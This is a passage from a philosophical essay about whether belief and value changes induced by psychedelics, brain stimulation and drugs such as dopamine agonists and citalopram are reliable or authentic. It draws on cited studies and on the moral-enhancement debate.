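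Zeifman, Spriggs and colleagues tested part of the theory in *From relaxed beliefs under psychedelics (REBUS) to revised beliefs after psychedelics (REBAS)* (2025). People became less confident of their negative beliefs about themselves after 25 mg of psilocybin, but not after 1 mg. Those whose confidence fell most also tended to report the largest gains in well-being four weeks later. Zeifman's group calls for replication in larger samples and in patients. Loosening of beliefs can't explain every change, since Timmermann's group found that some people who had been undecided about panpsychism became convinced of it.

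*REBUS and the Anarchic Brain*, which sets out the theory, mentions a common remark about psychedelic therapy in the 1950s and 1960s, that Freudian therapists found Freudian material in their patients' experiences and Jungian therapists found Jungian material. The paper suggests this may be too sweeping, because two therapists could be interpreting the same genuine memory differently. Even so, a patient whose assumptions have loosened will find it hard to tell how much of an insight came from her therapist.

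### Insights that feel true

In *Philosophy of Psychedelics* (2021), the philosopher Chris Letheby answers the objection that psychedelic therapy works by giving patients comforting delusions about the universe. He argues that patients improve mainly because their beliefs about themselves change, for example when a smoker stops thinking of smoking as part of who he is. Letheby admits that some of these insights are genuine and others are "placebo insights", and that there is no general formula for telling them apart. Patients have to examine their insights afterwards, when sober.

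Caporuscio (2022), in *Belief Now, True Belief Later*, doubts that insights about oneself are any more likely to be accurate than insights about the world, since loosened assumptions can help or mislead people about either. But she argues that beliefs about oneself can become true when people act on them. In her example, Maria has kept people at a distance for most of her adult life. During a psychedelic session, she comes to believe that she has a deep desire for human connection. This may be false at the time, but it becomes true if she acts on it for months, opening up to her family and enjoying their company. She also comes to believe that all moments in time are equally real, but nothing she does can affect whether that is true.

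Maria resembles William James's climber, whose confidence helped him make the leap. Caporuscio recognises that the same process can do harm. Someone who comes out of a bad session convinced that she can never be happy may live in a way that proves her right. A belief that later comes true may also have an illegitimate origin, for example if a manipulative guide had persuaded Maria that she needed his company in particular.

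Experiments without drugs show how easily people can have false insights. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2022) asked 150 students to study lists of ten related words and then solve anagrams. One list contained words such as "flowerpot", "shovel" and "seedling", and one of the anagrams that followed was "endanger", scrambled to look like "gardener". Students gave a wrong answer with an "Aha" feeling on 37 per cent of these misleading anagrams, compared with 7 to 9 per cent of the others.

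False insights felt slightly weaker than correct ones, averaging 5.81 out of 10 against 6.12. Individual ratings varied by far more than this difference, so a student could not have used the strength of the feeling to tell her correct answers from her wrong ones. Students solved only about 15 per cent of the misleading anagrams. Even if every correct solution came with an "Aha", at least seven in ten of the insights on those anagrams were wrong.

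*The Aha! Glow* reports that, across many kinds of puzzle, solutions that come with a feeling of insight are more likely to be correct than solutions people work out step by step. The feeling is evidently less reliable when somebody has arranged misleading clues. People can also attribute the feeling to the wrong thing. The Vice article *The Insights Psychedelics Give You Aren't Always True* describes work in which people were more inclined to accept statements such as "free will is an illusion" if they first had to unscramble a key word like "illusion".

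None of these puzzles involved psychedelics, which may produce insights differently. But they support Letheby's advice to check insights when sober, and they suggest that this should involve more than asking whether an insight still feels right. In another of Caporuscio's examples, Maria becomes convinced that a relative she had thought selfish is actually anxious. She can ask people who know him, and see whether he behaves generously when nothing is worrying him. She has no comparable way to check her belief about time. If the drug has lastingly changed which metaphysical ideas seem plausible to her, even her sober judgement of that belief isn't independent of the drug.

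### Reported changes in values

Some people also say that psychedelics have changed what they care about. *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values* (Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues, 2026) analysed a trial in which 89 healthy volunteers received either a placebo or 10 or 25 mg of psilocybin. Eight and 85 days later, the volunteers rated how far their values had changed since the session, from −2 (strongly decreased) to +2 (strongly increased).

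| Reported change after 85 days | Placebo | 10 mg | 25 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appreciation of life | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Self-acceptance | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Concern for others | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Concern with worldly achievement | 0.01 | −0.24 | −0.09 |

Volunteers who had felt more euphoria and unity with their surroundings during the session tended to report larger changes. But the groups didn't differ on standard measures of personality, or on empathy and social responsibility, which the same trial had measured before and after the session. If psilocybin had made people care much more about others, one would expect the empathy scores to show it.

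The volunteers may have changed in ways that the empathy scale did not detect. They may also have remembered their old values as more selfish than they were, especially since most would have guessed that they had taken a drug with a reputation for changing lives. This is a problem for any endorsement test that relies on a person comparing her earlier and later values, because she may sincerely approve of a change that did not happen.

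### Deciding with the stimulator off

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that deliver a current to one region of the brain. The treatment can greatly relieve the stiffness and tremor of Parkinson's disease. In 2004 the Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old patient in whom it also caused mania. According to *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, medication could not control the mania, and his doctors considered him incapable of informed consent while the stimulator was on.

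With the stimulator off, the patient was clear-headed but so disabled that he would need to live in a nursing home. With it on, he could move but would need to live in a psychiatric hospital. His doctors switched it off and asked him to decide. He chose to have it on, and they admitted him to a psychiatric hospital.

The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggests that the patient may have felt more authentic with the stimulator on and alienated from his life without it. She didn't have his own account of his reasons, though, and he may just have preferred mania to being unable to move.

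His doctors followed the choice he made in the state in which he could understand his situation and weigh the alternatives. That criterion didn't depend on which of his two selves came first or whose values the doctors preferred. He also knew more about the change than L. A. Paul's future vampire does, because he had already lived with the mania. The choice was reversible, but he had to rely on other people to reverse it because he would not be competent to ask for that while manic.

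Competence won't always settle the matter. Suppose stimulation made a patient cheerful and careless about money, but left her able to understand and weigh her choices. She wants the stimulator kept on when it is on and left off when it is off. She is competent in both states, so her doctors would face the same disagreement between earlier and later selves that endorsement couldn't resolve. A patient may also lack competence without stimulation. Mandarelli, Moretti and colleagues (2018), in *Informed Consent Decision-Making in Deep Brain Stimulation*, point out that many of the disorders it treats can impair memory, attention and decision-making.

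### Compulsions caused by treatment

*Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* describes a 64-year-old man who attacked staff and family members two days after his operation. He also tried to steal electric wires and bath towels. His aggression rose and fell with the strength of the stimulation, and his doctors controlled his symptoms with an antipsychotic. The paper compares such patients to Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who acts on a desire he rejects.

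Drugs for Parkinson's disease can cause compulsions too. The disease destroys cells that produce dopamine, a chemical that helps control movement and is involved in reward, and drugs called dopamine agonists imitate it. In 2010 Daniel Weintraub and colleagues reported on 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada. About 17 per cent of those taking a dopamine agonist had a problem with gambling, shopping, sex or binge eating, compared with about 7 per cent of those not taking one. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but doctors have also described patients who stopped gambling after their dose was reduced, which is better evidence that the drug caused it.

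Suppose a retired teacher who never cared for gambling starts spending his nights at a casino after taking such a drug. On Frankfurt's account, the craving is alien to him if he hates it, like an unwilling addict's. But if he loves his new life and doesn't want to change, the craving counts as his own, even though the drug produced it. His family would probably think he was in more trouble in the second case, because he would have no reason to tell his doctor about the gambling.

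### A drug that changes moral judgement

Citalopram, an antidepressant that many people take, may affect moral judgement. It increases the activity of the brain chemical serotonin. In 2010 Molly Crockett and colleagues gave healthy volunteers a single dose. On the drug, the volunteers were less willing to approve of directly harming one person to save several others, for example by pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley.

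It isn't clear that citalopram made the volunteers more sensitive to a moral reason. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* describes the hypothesis that serotonin makes people hold back when they expect something unpleasant. If citalopram works that way, the volunteers may have rejected the push because imagining it felt worse, just as they might hesitate to put a hand in cold water.

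In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015), volunteers could earn money by allowing painful electric shocks to themselves or to a stranger. Without a drug, most people need more money to hurt a stranger than to hurt themselves. Citalopram made volunteers more reluctant to allow shocks to either person. Levodopa, a drug that the body turns into dopamine, reduced the extra reluctance to hurt the stranger. The experiment supports the earlier finding that citalopram increases aversion to harm, but it used a different task, and Crockett led both studies, so it isn't an independent replication. A single dose in healthy people may also have different effects from months of treatment in patients with depression.

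### The dispute over moral enhancement

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have argued since 2008 that researchers should look for drugs and other biological means of making people morally better. Modern technology allows a few people to kill millions, they say, while our moral feelings evolved in small groups and hardly respond to distant or future suffering. Making people cleverer without making them kinder would increase the danger. They think education has not been enough, so people should use a safe drug if it could strengthen altruism and the sense of justice.

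John Harris, who supports most other kinds of biological enhancement, objects that such a drug could take away people's freedom to do wrong, and that there is no virtue in doing what one cannot avoid doing. Persson and Savulescu reply that a person who is kind by nature, and could never bring herself to torture someone, is no less free than a person who could. A drug that made others as kind as she is would leave them as free as she is. They also imagine a "God Machine" that monitors everyone's thoughts and intervenes only when someone is about to do something gravely immoral, such as murder. This would take away some freedom, but they think preventing such acts could be worth it.

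Harris also thinks the drugs would target the wrong thing. *Normal Human Variation* quotes him and Sarah Chan as saying that the most reliable methods of moral enhancement are education, the influence of parents and peers, example and moral reasoning. It also describes his argument, based on the citalopram experiment, that if it is sometimes right to harm one person to save many, a drug that makes people recoil from doing so could make them act worse. This is a good objection to treating citalopram as a moral enhancer. It is weaker against a drug that improved people's ability to notice suffering, which could also help them reason better.

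In their reply about freedom, Persson and Savulescu compare people by the character they have and say little about how they got it. By that comparison, Mele's Beth is as free as Ann because she ends up with the same values, but the dean still wronged her. Their argument is therefore more convincing for adults who choose the drug than for a programme that gives it to everyone. The God Machine would fail nearly every historical test, because it blocks an intention without giving the person any reason to drop it.

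A choice to take a moral drug could be much like Giang's choice to spend more time with Gail. Suppose a man knows he is callous towards his elderly father and wishes he weren't. He takes a drug that makes him feel other people's distress more keenly for an afternoon, spends the afternoon with his father, and finds out how lonely his father is. What he learns is true, he can check it the next day, and he can decide whether to visit again. If the drug merely made visiting his father feel pleasant, he would visit just as gladly even if his father preferred to be alone.

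### Where the criteria disagree

The table applies four of the criteria to a person who gives up materialism after a psilocybin ceremony, the Dutch patient, and the retired teacher who gambles.

| Criterion | New metaphysical belief | Mania under stimulation | Gambling under a dopamine drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Doubtful, since nobody can check the belief and the group may have influenced it | Fails for beliefs formed while manic | Doesn't apply to the desire itself, but beliefs such as "I'm due a win" fail |
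| Present values | Passes if she wanted to explore such ideas | Passes, since he preferred mania to immobility | Fails for the gambling, though he may have wanted the drug even at that risk |
| Endorsement | Probably passes afterwards, but the drug may have produced the approval | Passes beforehand, and his approval while manic carries little weight | Depends on whether he hates the craving or enjoys it |
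| History | Mixed, since she chose the session but was unusually suggestible during it | The decision passes, because he was competent and others could reverse it | Fails, because the craving arose without his consent and bypassed his judgement |

The criteria disagree about the Dutch patient partly because they apply to different things. His present values favoured accepting mania in order to be able to move. That makes his decision legitimate, but it doesn't make everything he wants while manic his considered wish. If he asked his bank while manic to give his savings to a stranger, the bank should not treat his consent to the stimulator as consent to the gift. He accepted the mania as a side effect, as the scientist who wanted a research grant might have accepted a belief in God.

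The gambler's case depends on what he knew. Suppose his doctor had warned him and he took the drug anyway, after asking his daughter to watch his bank account and call the doctor if he began to gamble. The whole arrangement would fit the values he held before treatment, and he would have kept a way to reverse the change even if he stopped wanting to. The craving would still not be a response to any reason, since it would persist however much he lost. But he would have knowingly taken the risk for his health, whereas a patient whose doctor never mentioned gambling had no chance to decide whether to take that risk.

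Reliability conflicts most sharply with the other criteria in the case of the new metaphysical belief. The person chose the ceremony, feels better for it and is glad that her outlook has changed. Timmermann's group found that people who moved further from materialism tended to gain more in well-being, and if so, many will be pleased with beliefs they have no good evidence for. Her gladness might help justify a change of values, but it is no evidence that rocks are conscious unless she would have been less glad if they were not.

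The group suggests that organisers and therapists may need to warn people beforehand that their beliefs could change. A warning gives someone the chance to refuse and a reason to be careful about her conclusions, but it doesn't make those conclusions more accurate. After the session, she could keep whatever she learned about herself that holds up when she checks it, and return to the level of confidence in materialism that her evidence supported before she took the drug.
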